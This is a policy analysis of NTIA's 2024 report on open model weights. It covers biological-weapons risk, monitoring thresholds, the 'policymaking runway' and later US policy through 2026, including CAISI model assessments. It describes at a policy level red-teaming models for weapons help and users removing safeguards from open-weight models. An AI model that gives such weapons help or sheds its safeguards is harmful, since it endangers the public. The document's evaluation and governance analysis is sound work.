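- Other countries might continue to publish weights.
- A ban would cut off some of the evidence needed to judge the risks.
- The government can still restrict future models if the evidence changes.

Together these make a reasonable case for leaving general language models alone in 2024. Several of them are weaker for biology.

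### Weak evidence and the burden of proof

NTIA was right that the evidence both for and against biological risk was weak. The two experiments that compared people with and without a chatbot were small, and neither tested laboratory work or design tools.

The weak evidence did not settle the policy, so NTIA had to decide what developers could do while the question was open. It decided that they could keep publishing model weights, and it made that decision fairly hard to reverse. It wrote that restrictions on access "should require significant evidence of risk", and that the government should consider intervening once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a nonprofit policy group, called this a relatively high standard. Elsewhere in the same chapter, NTIA required only that the risks "sufficiently" outweigh the benefits, without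 explaining the difference.

There are decent reasons for this default, since developers were already publishing weights, people were already benefiting, and a court might demand strong evidence before upholding a ban. But NTIA had not found that the benefits outweighed the risks, and wrote that models were changing too quickly for anyone to say. Its default therefore reflects a judgement about which mistake would be worse, and someone who thinks mainly about pandemics could reasonably disagree.

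### The costs of a narrow rule

Most of the drawbacks NTIA listed would come from broad restrictions. If the government kept all powerful language models private, academics would lose access to them and small companies would depend on a few large suppliers. A rule that covered only models trained on data about dangerous human viruses would not restrict Llama and would affect almost none of the businesses and research built on it.

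NTIA accepted that targeted restrictions might have fewer downsides. But it weighed the benefits of a narrow rule for biology against downsides that would mostly come from a broad rule, which makes restriction look worse than it should.

A narrow rule would still have drawbacks. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that supports open AI development, listed ESM-Fold among the open models that speed up research. ESM-Fold predicts the shapes of proteins, and a badly drafted rule could easily cover it. NTIA also pointed out that people make AI-generated child sexual abuse material with models far smaller than ten billion parameters, so a size limit would not stop them. Most biological design tools are also too small for a size limit to cover.

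### Foreign releases

NTIA argued that the risks would "persist regardless of U.S. policy" unless other countries able to build such models restricted them too. This is true of biological risk, since an attacker can download a model from any country and a pandemic can cross any border.

An American restriction could still help by delaying access. If foreign developers published a similar model a year later, there would have been an extra year to improve DNA screening or outbreak detection, though the benefit would depend on whether anyone used the time to do so.

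If foreign releases would make a ban useless in 2024, they could also make one useless in 2027, and preserving the option to restrict weights later, as NTIA wanted, would achieve very little. NTIA partly addressed this problem by asking the government to work with other countries on common rules, which would be just as good an idea if the government restricted weights now.

Foreign releases are a stronger argument for defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. In its fact sheet on the report, NTIA (2024) gave restricting access to "material components" as one way the government could address biological risks instead of restricting models. A company that refuses to sell dangerous DNA can stop a customer whether the instructions came from a Chinese or an American model.

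### The evidence a ban would cut off

NTIA thought that prohibiting the release of "some or all" of these models would limit the collection of evidence. Outside researchers need weights for some biosecurity work. Gopal and colleagues could not have tested an altered Llama 2 without them, and researchers have to be able to fine-tune a model to find out how well its safeguards survive fine-tuning.

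A ban on new releases would still leave researchers with Llama 3, Evo and every other model already public. Companies and the government could still test unreleased models, and developers could give vetted researchers private access, an arrangement NTIA itself described. OpenAI, for example, had run its experiment with a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, and it never published the weights.

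A public release mainly adds evidence about what the public does with a model. That evidence is valuable for a harm such as biased lending, which officials can see and correct, but for biological weapons it might be an attack. NTIA also wrote that research on released models gives "relatively little support" for conclusions about future ones, which weakens its argument that releases are needed to inform later decisions.

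### Whether the option to restrict survives

NTIA said its recommendation preserved the option of restricting "certain future classes" of weights. That option lasts only until a developer publishes the weights, as NTIA recognised.

A developer can delay publishing a model and still publish it later, but if the government delays restricting it, the developer may publish it in the meantime, and nobody can undo that.

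Some invented numbers show when this difference matters. Suppose an open-weight model would bring benefits worth 10 a year for five years, but would also cause harm worth 500 if it turned out to be dangerous. Suppose too that a year of testing would reliably show whether it was dangerous, and that the developer would then publish it only if it was safe. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected values are:

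publish now: 50 − 500*p*

test for a year first: 40 × (1 − *p*)

| Probability of danger | Publish now | Test for a year first | Never publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | 39.6 | 0 |
| 5% | 25 | 38 | 0 |

Testing first is the better choice when the probability is above about 2.2 percent. A permanent ban is the worst choice in both rows, so someone who compared only a ban with immediate release would choose release both times, even at 5 percent, where testing first is better. Real tests are less reliable than the example assumes, and a delay is worth less if someone else publishes a similar model during the year. But the example shows why a temporary delay should be considered separately from a ban. NTIA mentioned release in stages as one form of restriction but did not weigh it separately.

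Because open-weight releases cannot be reversed, NTIA proposed acting before a dangerous ability reaches an open-weight model. The government would monitor leading closed models, which generally gain new abilities first. NTIA called the delay before those abilities appear in open-weight models the "policymaking runway", and expected it to last "months or years".

This is a good answer if the government can notice a dangerous ability, decide what to do and put a rule into effect before open-weight models gain the ability too, which could be difficult. Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, a week before NTIA published its report. According to CSET (2024), the research group at Georgetown University, the model reportedly performed about as well as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 on a variety of benchmarks. GPT-4 had been public for 16 months by then, but Claude 3.5 for only about one. NTIA's inquiry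 had taken nine months, and it produced advice rather than a rule. A government that needed nine months to act would have finished seven months before Llama 3.1's release if the dangerous ability had first appeared in GPT-4, but about eight months after the release if it had first appeared in Claude 3.5.

Those benchmarks measured general ability, and open-weight models might take more or less time to catch up in biology. Withers had thought that they might fall further behind. The government could also gain time by testing closed models before their release, as NIST's new US AI Safety Institute planned to do.

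Watching closed models helps much less with biological design tools, since academic laboratories publish many of the leading ones openly. The best chance to find a danger in those tools is before their first release. NTIA recommended that the government decide which models should be tested before developers publish their weights. This was probably its most useful proposal for biology, but NTIA did not say whether a developer would have to withhold a model that did badly in testing.

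The government's ability to restrict models also depends on people and laws. NTIA admitted that the government was not yet equipped to track many of the risks or handle them well. It named the Export Administration Act as a possible legal basis for restrictions, although Congress had replaced most of that act in 2018, and largely left questions of legal authority to others. In a note, it quoted Johns Hopkins' view that the government should not impose export controls "today" but should prepare them. NTIA agreed that the government should not impose controls at that time, but did little about preparing them.

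Some of this preparation still seemed to be missing two years later, when the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 and members of Congress did not know what rules it was following. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026) reports that four members then asked the department about its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria.

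### "Not now" and "never"

NTIA advised against restrictions "at this time". It was equally clear that it could not rule them out for the future.

NTIA's fact sheet on the report was less clear and gave narrower advice. It advised the government not to restrict weights "for currently available systems". Restricting models that people have already downloaded would achieve little, so this advice rules out almost no useful restriction and would allow the government to restrict the next model released. The report's phrase "at this time" covers new models too, until the evidence changes.

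NTIA (2024) headlined its press release "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation". NTIA did want the government to encourage the benefits of openness, for example by paying for research, but the headline omits that it declined to say whether those benefits outweighed the risks.

News coverage of the report varied. O'Brien's Associated Press story, *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (2024), kept the qualification "for now" in its headline. It quoted Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, as saying that the report took "a more balanced view" than the warnings of a year earlier. Rediff Money, an Indian site, published much the same story under the title *White House Backs Open-Source AI* (2024), but its summary wrongly claimed that NTIA had found the potential benefits to outweigh the risks.

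Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* reports that NTIA found weights "should be publicly available", though it mentions possible restrictions further down. Broadband Breakfast's *Biden-Harris Administration Wants to Keep AI Models Open* (2024) describes the advice as keeping large models accessible to everyone, and mentions monitoring but not possible later restrictions.

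Supporters of open weights also tended to leave out NTIA's openness to later restrictions. Public Knowledge summarised the recommendation as monitoring the risks "without restricting" publication, with no mention of time. The AI Alliance accurately quoted the "at this time" sentence and the one after it, but stopped just before NTIA's statement that it was preserving the option to restrict some weights later. These omissions may have led people to think that NTIA had settled whether to restrict open weights, which it had deliberately left undecided.

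### How people received the report

Most of the public reaction came from existing supporters of open weights, who were pleased. Public Knowledge called the advice "an important policy landmark" and welcomed the plan to expand the government's capacity to monitor AI and respond flexibly. The policy director of New America's Open Technology Institute, in *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024), praised NTIA for recognising open models' benefits to public safety as well as to research and competition. IBM, which publishes open-weight models, told Nextgov that the report should accelerate investment in open AI.

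*Doomsday Isn't Coming, But Politicization Might Be*, a post in favour of open weights from the newsletter From the New World, praises the report's discussion of weapons in particular, including NTIA's point that making a weapon is often harder than learning how to make one. The post also notes that NTIA listed three approaches and picked the middle one, "in classic agency report style".

The most careful defence came from Venzke (2024), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, who argued in *NTIA's Balanced Approach* that the recommendation was more than "wait and see" because it included government investment in the staff and systems needed to assess harms and respond to them. This is the best reading of the report, but it makes the advice conditional on that investment. Without it, the government would be following only the advice not to restrict anything.

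In August 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote a letter opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models test them for catastrophic abilities. In the letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she cited NTIA's advice, including the words "at this time". State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, argued in his reply, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), that leading models were getting close to being dangerously useful for building biological weapons, but he did not mention the NTIA report.

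Direct criticism of the report from AI safety or biosecurity groups is hard to find. The closest is *Setting the Record Straight*, from Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the California bill. In it, Gandhi told Lofgren and other House Democrats that society should not wait for "perfect information about risk" before reducing it. NTIA had not asked for perfect information, though it also had not said how much information would be enough.

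## How was monitoring supposed to work for a weapons risk?

NTIA wanted the government to notice a dangerous ability before it reached an open-weight model, and to have already worked out how it might respond. Its three-step plan was to collect evidence, evaluate it, and act on the evaluations. In an appendix, NTIA worked through an example in which AI lets more people make a weapon.

### Collecting evidence

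NTIA recommended that the government standardise how people test and audit AI models, encourage audits of certain closed models, and require those audits where it had the authority. The most useful models to audit were closed ones that could do more than the best open-weight models, because they showed what open-weight models might soon be able to do. NTIA also wanted the government to publish the results of pre-release tests as far as possible. For biology, the government may not be able to publish much, because a detailed account of what a model got right could help an attacker.

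The government would also do its own research and fund research by others. NTIA listed CBRN weapons among the subjects and singled out only biology, adding "in particular, bio risks". It did not propose specific experiments, although the studies available in 2024 had obvious gaps, such as laboratory work and biological design tools.

The government would keep a portfolio of risk cases, including unlikely ones. Each case would have one or more indicators, a threshold for each, and a list of possible responses. An indicator could be a property of a model, such as its ability to control equipment, or a condition in the world around it, such as how easily people can buy certain materials.

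When an indicator reached its threshold, the government "should consider intervening", so crossing a threshold would start a discussion but not trigger a restriction. Citing NTIA, Zhang (2026) observes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that governments recognise withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear mechanism for escalating to it.

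### Leading indicators and the policymaking runway

A leading indicator is an early sign of an ability that open-weight models do not have yet but probably will. NTIA's main example was the performance of the best closed models. It also suggested comparing open-weight and closed models on complex tasks over time, to see when the open ones were about to catch up. The lag between the two is how long policymakers have to prepare.

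In its 2024 Federal Register notice, NTIA had asked commenters to estimate this delay. It quoted their answers in a note to its report, *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The Center for AI Policy estimated about 18 months, and Unlearn.AI, a company that uses AI in clinical trials, estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which developed Stable Diffusion, counted about eight months between GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-70B. Meta thought no general estimate was possible.

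Stability AI also counted about ten months from GPT-3.5 to another open-weight model, Falcon-180B. It described Llama 2-70B as rivalling GPT-3.5 and Falcon-180B as exceeding it, so the two figures measure slightly different things. Before relying on this lag, an official would have to decide when a closed model has an ability and what counts as an open model matching it. More recent measurements of the lag tend to be short, such as the four to seven months for cyber capabilities in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

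All these estimates concern general ability or hacking. Unlearn.AI expected longer delays in fields that need much specialist knowledge or data, which might include biology. NTIA did not estimate a separate runway for biology, which would have required biological tests of both kinds of model.

The second step, evaluation, also included deciding which models to watch. NTIA expected parameter counts and training computation to become outdated as measures of capability, so it listed ten factors to consider, including the confidentiality of the training data, a model's performance on particular tasks, and the types of information it can process, such as genetic data. These factors would let the government monitor a small biological design tool that fell outside the executive order's definition.

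### Why biology needs a longer runway

NTIA presented the runway mainly as time to decide on restrictions. It is also time to build defences, which take much longer to build for some harms than for others. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) pointed out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users over the internet. But some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, and there is still no vaccine for HIV.

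In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the same period an "adaptation buffer". For biology, she suggests using it to screen DNA orders, develop antivirals that work against many viruses, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring, though she presents these ideas as a non-specialist's sketch. She also argues that the period always ends, because the cost of reproducing an ability falls quickly once somebody has achieved it. On this view, a restriction can lengthen the period but cannot replace the defences.

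Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, provides a way to put numbers on this. Suppose that selected defenders get a new ability early. Their head start works only if they finish deploying a defence before attackers get the ability by another route, such as stealing the weights, and before the ability becomes public. If defenders and attackers each have a constant chance of succeeding per unit of time, the probability that the defenders finish first is:

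μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is 1 divided by the average number of years the defenders need, λ is 1 divided by the average number of years the attackers need, and τ is the head start in years. The table below uses invented deployment times and Commey's illustrative value of 0.95 for λ, which means sophisticated attackers need about a year on average.

| Average time to deploy the defence | Six-month runway | Two-year runway |
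|---|---|---|
| One month, such as a software fix | 93% | 93% |
| Three years, such as a new vaccine | 12% | 24% |

A longer lead time doubles the chance of finishing the vaccine but hardly matters for the software fix, which is usually ready anyway. The 12 percent is probably too high, because it assumes a constant chance of success and nobody can finish a vaccine in the first few weeks. Even two years is usually not enough, which is a good reason to start on slow biological defences before any indicator reaches its threshold.

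### Possible responses

In the third step, the government would choose a response. The most severe was to block all public access to a model, including through a website or API. A milder one was to allow a hosted service but prohibit publishing the weights. The government could also order hosting sites to keep restricted weights off their platforms.

Other responses, such as restricting materials or limiting access to CBRN datasets, would not involve the model's weights. NTIA expected such measures to be the most effective in many cases.

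### The appendix's decision table

NTIA's *Appendix* applies the three steps to one risk, that AI models could make a malicious person or group inside the United States more likely to make and use a weapon. The models might do this by increasing the number of people able to make one and by reducing the team size and coordination needed. NTIA distinguished this from the risk that sophisticated scientists create new and more potent weapons. It did not specify the kind of weapon.

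NTIA suggested two indicators. One was the education a person would need to make the weapon with the model's help, ranging from a specialised doctorate to an average adult's education. The other was where the person could get the materials, ranging from heavily regulated specialist suppliers to a local shop or the internet. To measure these, evaluators could begin by "red-teaming" the best open-weight and closed models, or deliberately trying to get dangerous help from them. Experts would then judge how much assistance the model added and whether its output included a way to use materials that are easier to buy.

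There were four options:

- 0: do nothing
- 1: restrict open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model
- 2: restrict access to specific materials
- 3: add security controls when customers fine-tune closed models on certain data, such as biological data

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
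| Local shop or internet | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In NTIA's example, a model enables someone with a specialised master's degree to make a weapon using materials that specialist suppliers sell without legal restrictions. NTIA said the government should then consider restricting either that class of models or the materials.

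If the model helps only people with a specialised doctorate, and the materials are heavily regulated, the government does nothing. NTIA did not give its reasons, but they are probably that few people have such a doctorate, some of them might not need the model, and a licensed seller may notice a suspicious buyer.

When an average person could make the weapon but the materials are still heavily regulated, the only option is to restrict models. Presumably regulating the materials further would achieve little, and the number of possible attackers has become enormous. But it is odd that option 3, controlling fine-tuning, is no longer available. It is available when the materials are lightly regulated, and stricter rules on materials do not make it less useful.

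A more basic problem with the web version of the appendix is that its list numbers the options from 1 to 4, while its table still uses 0 to 3. The table assigns option 1 to the average person, and the list defines option 1 as "do nothing", so a reader who followed the list literally would do nothing about that group.

A single model could change both indicators. If it gave clearer instructions and found a substitute for a licensed material, the weapon might move from the doctorate column to the bachelor's column and from the heavily regulated row to the lightly regulated row. The government would then go from doing nothing to considering all three kinds of restriction.

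### What the table leaves out

NTIA wrote that it meant the template to show "how the decision-making process might work" and was not proposing specific thresholds or responses. Experts would maintain the real risk cases, and NTIA wanted agencies that already monitored such risks to take the lead in their own fields. Even for an illustration, the table's omissions show how much work remained.

It does not account for the probability or scale of harm. Risk usually means both, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. Suppose one model gives a master's graduate a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a weapon that would kill ten people, and another gives the same graduate a 1 in 10 chance of making one that would kill a million. The expected deaths per attempt are 0.01 and 100,000, but both models belong in the same cell if the materials are equally easy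 to get. NTIA suggested that evaluators might keep several risk profiles, which would at least let them treat a pandemic virus separately from a toxin.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which the Centre for the Governance of AI published a month before NTIA's report, recommends a better order of work, in which companies first decide how much additional risk is too much and then use that limit to choose which abilities should cause concern. In practice, companies would mostly rely on the abilities, because those are easier to measure. NTIA's table lists abilities but not the risk limit that would justify choosing them.

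The options also don't depend on a model's benefits, although elsewhere NTIA wanted officials to consider those benefits fully when setting thresholds. Officials would have the same options for a model that hundreds of hospitals use as for one that nobody uses.

NTIA left the choice to "the government agency responsible for managing the risk scenario" but didn't name one for biological weapons, even though the options might involve several agencies. For example, an agency that regulates laboratory materials might have no power over model weights, and could favour the option it controls.

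The meaning of "enabled by AI" is also unclear. NTIA told experts to consider the additional help a model gives, but the indicator records only the education a person needs when using it. If a hobbyist could already make a weapon with a search engine, a model that gives no additional help might still be placed in the hobbyist column. The table does not specify how many people must succeed, how long they may take, or whether they must make the weapon or only write a plausible plan.

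Education is a rough measure of ability. In RAND's experiment, the team with the best plan consisted of language-model specialists without a background in biology. Zhang proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Researchers would specify these six attributes before a test, as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. That would make results easier to compare, although a table with all six would be much harder to use. NTIA's indicators also don't measure team size or coordination, even though both are part of the risk it described.

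The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one. One advantage of using an absolute level of education is that the table would show this buildup. Each model in a series might help only slightly more than the last, but together they could lower the requirement from a master's degree to a bachelor's.

By then, however, it might be too late for option 1. The table does not distinguish between an ability found in a closed model, when the government still has time to act, and one found in weights that people have already downloaded, when restricting models can limit only later releases. Yet restricting models is the only response the table offers for an average person with heavily regulated materials.

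### Capacity and legal authority

NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet run this system, and a large part of its recommendation was to increase the government's capacity. It wanted the government to hire technical specialists, social scientists, lawyers and policy analysts, and said monitoring would also need secure storage for research and proprietary data. It expected the cost to be significant but gave no estimate.

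NTIA also largely did not examine the government's legal authority. It suggested in a note that courts would probably be more accepting of a restriction based on a model's non-expressive behavior, such as evading human control. A language model's instructions for making a pathogen look much more like speech, so the risk in the appendix may be one of the harder cases for option 1, at least when the help comes as text.

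## What did federal policy do with the recommendation?

The government followed NTIA's advice not to restrict open weights, but it built only part of the monitoring NTIA had recommended. As of late 2026, no federal rule barred American developers from publishing a model's weights because of its biological capabilities. Officials tested many more models than in 2024, though mostly for hacking ability and with the developers' voluntary cooperation. They had not published a threshold for biological danger.

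Federal policy may have matched NTIA's advice without being influenced by it. The report had no legal force, and other agencies were already working on some of the same ideas. The best evidence of influence would be a citation in a later policy document, but few of the main ones appear to cite the report.

### Testing and guidance under Biden

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, released the first draft of its guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), on 26 July 2024, four days before NTIA's report came out. The draft is therefore not evidence of the report's influence, though NIST and NTIA both belong to the Department of Commerce and their staff may have shared ideas.

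The guidance is voluntary and sets out seven objectives, starting with predicting how people might misuse a model and ending with being open about the risks. It advises developers to consider, before releasing a model's weights, that they will have very few ways to undo the release, but it does not tell them to keep weights private.

NTIA's report reached the U.S. AI Safety Institute through public comments on the first draft of the Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. TechFreedom (2024), a technology policy group, cited the report. Abbate and Lekas, of the Software & Information Industry Association, asked for a marginal risk framework that would distinguish widely open models from more controlled ones. The second draft (2025) put more emphasis on marginal risk and added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks.

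NTIA may have contributed to that change, but so may many others. The AI Alliance wrote that NIST had adopted many of the Alliance's recommendations, and Kapoor and colleagues were promoting the idea of marginal risk before either agency published anything.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute took comments on the second draft of its guidance until 15 March 2025, almost two months after Donald Trump returned to office. An update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) described the guidance as still active in August 2025, more than a year after the first draft. Even a final version would be voluntary because, as Just Security notes, NIST cannot make its guidelines mandatory.

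In August 2024 the Institute also signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency or include every leading developer. Late in 2024 the Institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and both tests covered biology. Because both models were closed, the tests provided the kind of leading indicator NTIA wanted.

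In October 2024 Biden made biological testing a more explicit duty in a National Security Memorandum on AI. The memorandum included these tasks:

- The AI Safety Institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models within 180 days, including tests of whether they could speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons.
- The Institute was to publish guidance on how developers could measure such abilities.
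- The Institute and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security were to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats.
- White House offices were to bring together research institutions and scientific publishers to agree on voluntary practices for publishing biological and chemical models and data that people might misuse.

The last task was the most relevant to biological design tools, many of which academic laboratories publish openly. That same month, the AI Safety Institute asked the public how to manage the risks of AI models trained on chemical and biological data.

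NTIA had also wanted more research on biological risks, but Biden's 2023 executive order is a more obvious source for the memorandum's tasks. The order had already called for testing guidance and for work on AI and biological weapons, and the memorandum told the Institute to build on that guidance. The timing left the tasks vulnerable, because the 180-day deadline fell in late April 2025, three months into the next presidency.

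NTIA had also suggested compelling disclosures where appropriate. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule requiring developers of the largest models to report to the government every quarter, including on their safety tests. The rule would have applied to both open and closed models, but Commerce had not finalized it when Biden left office.

### An export control that exempted open weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule. Most of the rule concerned exports of advanced chips, but according to its Federal Register notice, it also placed the first controls on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

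The diffusion rule's control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The 2023 executive order had used the same threshold for its reporting duties, but it also had a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which the diffusion rule did not include. A small biological design tool would therefore not have been covered, even if its developer had kept the weights private.

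Developers needed a licence to send controlled weights to any other country. According to the National Law Review, Commerce would usually approve exports to a group of allied countries and refuse them elsewhere. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* confirms that the rule did not control weights that anyone could freely download.

Under the exemption, a company with a very large model could have posted its weights publicly online without a licence, even though it might have been refused permission to send them to a single customer in Brazil.

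Commerce gave two main reasons for treating open weights differently. The best open-weight models were less capable than the best closed ones, and Commerce judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks. On the second point, Commerce went further than NTIA, which had declined to say whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

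There was also a legal reason unrelated to NTIA. As the National Law Review explains, American export rules do not apply to "published" software and technology, an exclusion much older than the debate about AI weights. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had warned NTIA about a similar exemption in international controls. The rule did allow Commerce to control models derived from open ones through extensive further training.

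The diffusion rule is consistent with NTIA's advice, but its exemption for open weights can be fully explained without that advice. The rule was also the closest the government came to the prepared export control that Johns Hopkins had wanted, because it created a formal category for model weights that officials could have widened later. To include open weights, they would still have had to deal with the exclusion for published material.

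Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, which also eliminated the planned category for model weights, according to an essay from the Harvard Law Review. The administration promised a replacement, but Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* found its likely contents unclear.

### From caution to promotion

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. This removed the main basis for the government's reporting demands on developers, and with it the easiest way to make disclosure compulsory. It lifted no restrictions on open-weight developers, because the order had never imposed any. NTIA had already completed the one task the order gave it on open weights.

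In June 2025 Commerce renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick criticised the use of national security as a pretext for regulation, but Commerce kept the centre's testing role. It told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks, naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

The administration stated its position on open weights most fully in July 2025, in *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan leaves the choice between open and closed release to developers and recommends that the government create a supportive environment for open models. It cites benefits for start-ups, businesses and academics, and adds that open American models could become global standards, giving the United States an advantage over China.

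The plan's position is closer to the third option NTIA had considered, accepting or promoting openness, than to the one NTIA chose. The plan even includes a role for NTIA in promoting openness, which is to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. NTIA had listed much the same benefits in 2024, but so had dozens of its commenters, and the plan does not credit NTIA's report.

The plan also warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon create new risks of biological and other weapons, and it calls for CAISI to test leading models for these risks with help from other agencies. For biosecurity, it recommends requiring institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, with government enforcement rather than voluntary promises. It also proposes a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious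 customers.

These measures fit NTIA's view that controlling materials would often work better than restricting models. But they were recommendations in a plan, and screening affects only those who order DNA from a supplier. The plan does not explain what the government should do if CAISI tests a model that is about to be released openly and finds that it gives serious help with a weapon. NTIA had kept the option of restricting model weights in such a case.

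### CAISI and the Chinese models

CAISI has done much of the monitoring NTIA described, though it has concentrated on models from China, whose developers now publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Its published assessments have covered biology unevenly.

| Model | Assessment | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, three models | September 2025 | Performance, cost, security and adoption |
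| Kimi K2 Thinking | Late 2025 | Hacking, software, scientific knowledge and mathematics |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Overall ability, compared with leading models |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Overall ability, hacking, security, and safeguards against hacking and biological misuse |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Hacking only |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presents the DeepSeek evaluation as much as a warning to companies and other users as a study of dangerous abilities. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* links the evaluation to the AI Action Plan, which called for assessments of foreign models. The plan is a much more direct source for this work than NTIA's recommendation. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI named scientific knowledge among the subjects it tested, but not biological misuse.

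The clearest test of biological misuse is in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI asked the model a private set of sensitive biological questions and measured how often it answered and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more questions than the American models. But CAISI says the test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a confident and completely wrong answer could score well.

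For open-weight models, accuracy probably matters more than willingness to answer because, as CAISI warns, users who run a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. CAISI did not test any version of the model with its built-in safeguards removed. It may have good reason not to publish a test of accuracy, since the results could help an attacker choose a model.

CAISI has been much more useful in measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones, and NTIA's time to make policy depends on that lag. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models. It found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

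These figures do not show how long open-weight models will take to match closed models in biology. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the gap can vary by subject. On a test of building software exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57 percent. On a set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 91 and 93 percent. The science test is too easy to separate the best models and has little to do with weapons, so it does not show that the biological gap has closed. Still, the results suggest that officials should not assume the lag for hacking also applies to biology.

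The assessment of Kimi K3 came closest to the timing NTIA had wanted. The Chinese company Moonshot AI offered the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. It showed that a government can test a model in the short interval before an open release, but it covered only hacking, and American officials had no obvious power to stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights.

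CAISI may know more about AI models' biological risks than it publishes. In 2026 NIST said that new agreements with developers would lead to tests for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. A group from several agencies, including the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, would run the tests. The administration did not disclose the benchmarks, the details of the agreements, or what would happen after a bad result.

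### A threshold for hacking

The White House adopted something like NTIA's system of indicators and thresholds in June 2026, but not for biology. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities, and Trump responded with Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention biology, open weights, or NTIA.

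Trump ordered agencies to create a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models exceeded a threshold and were therefore "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

The order has the main parts of NTIA's plan: an indicator, a threshold, an agency responsible for the decision, and a response. But the only response in the order is early access, which a developer can decline. Trump also specified that that part of the order did not authorise compulsory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. "Publication" would naturally include posting weights online.

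The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers refused to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. The order also relied on existing budgets, although NTIA had expected monitoring to need significant new resources.

Even 30 days of early access could be useful. If open-weight models are four months behind closed ones, as CAISI's hacking results for GLM-5.2 suggested, access to a closed model a month before release would give the government about five months instead of four before open-weight models catch up. The extra month would help with biology too if agencies used it to test for biological abilities, but the order calls for them to measure only hacking.

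The White House finished the detailed framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, cited three unnamed people familiar with the policy in reporting that the framework would not apply to open-weight models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, wrote that the exemption covered models made by American companies.

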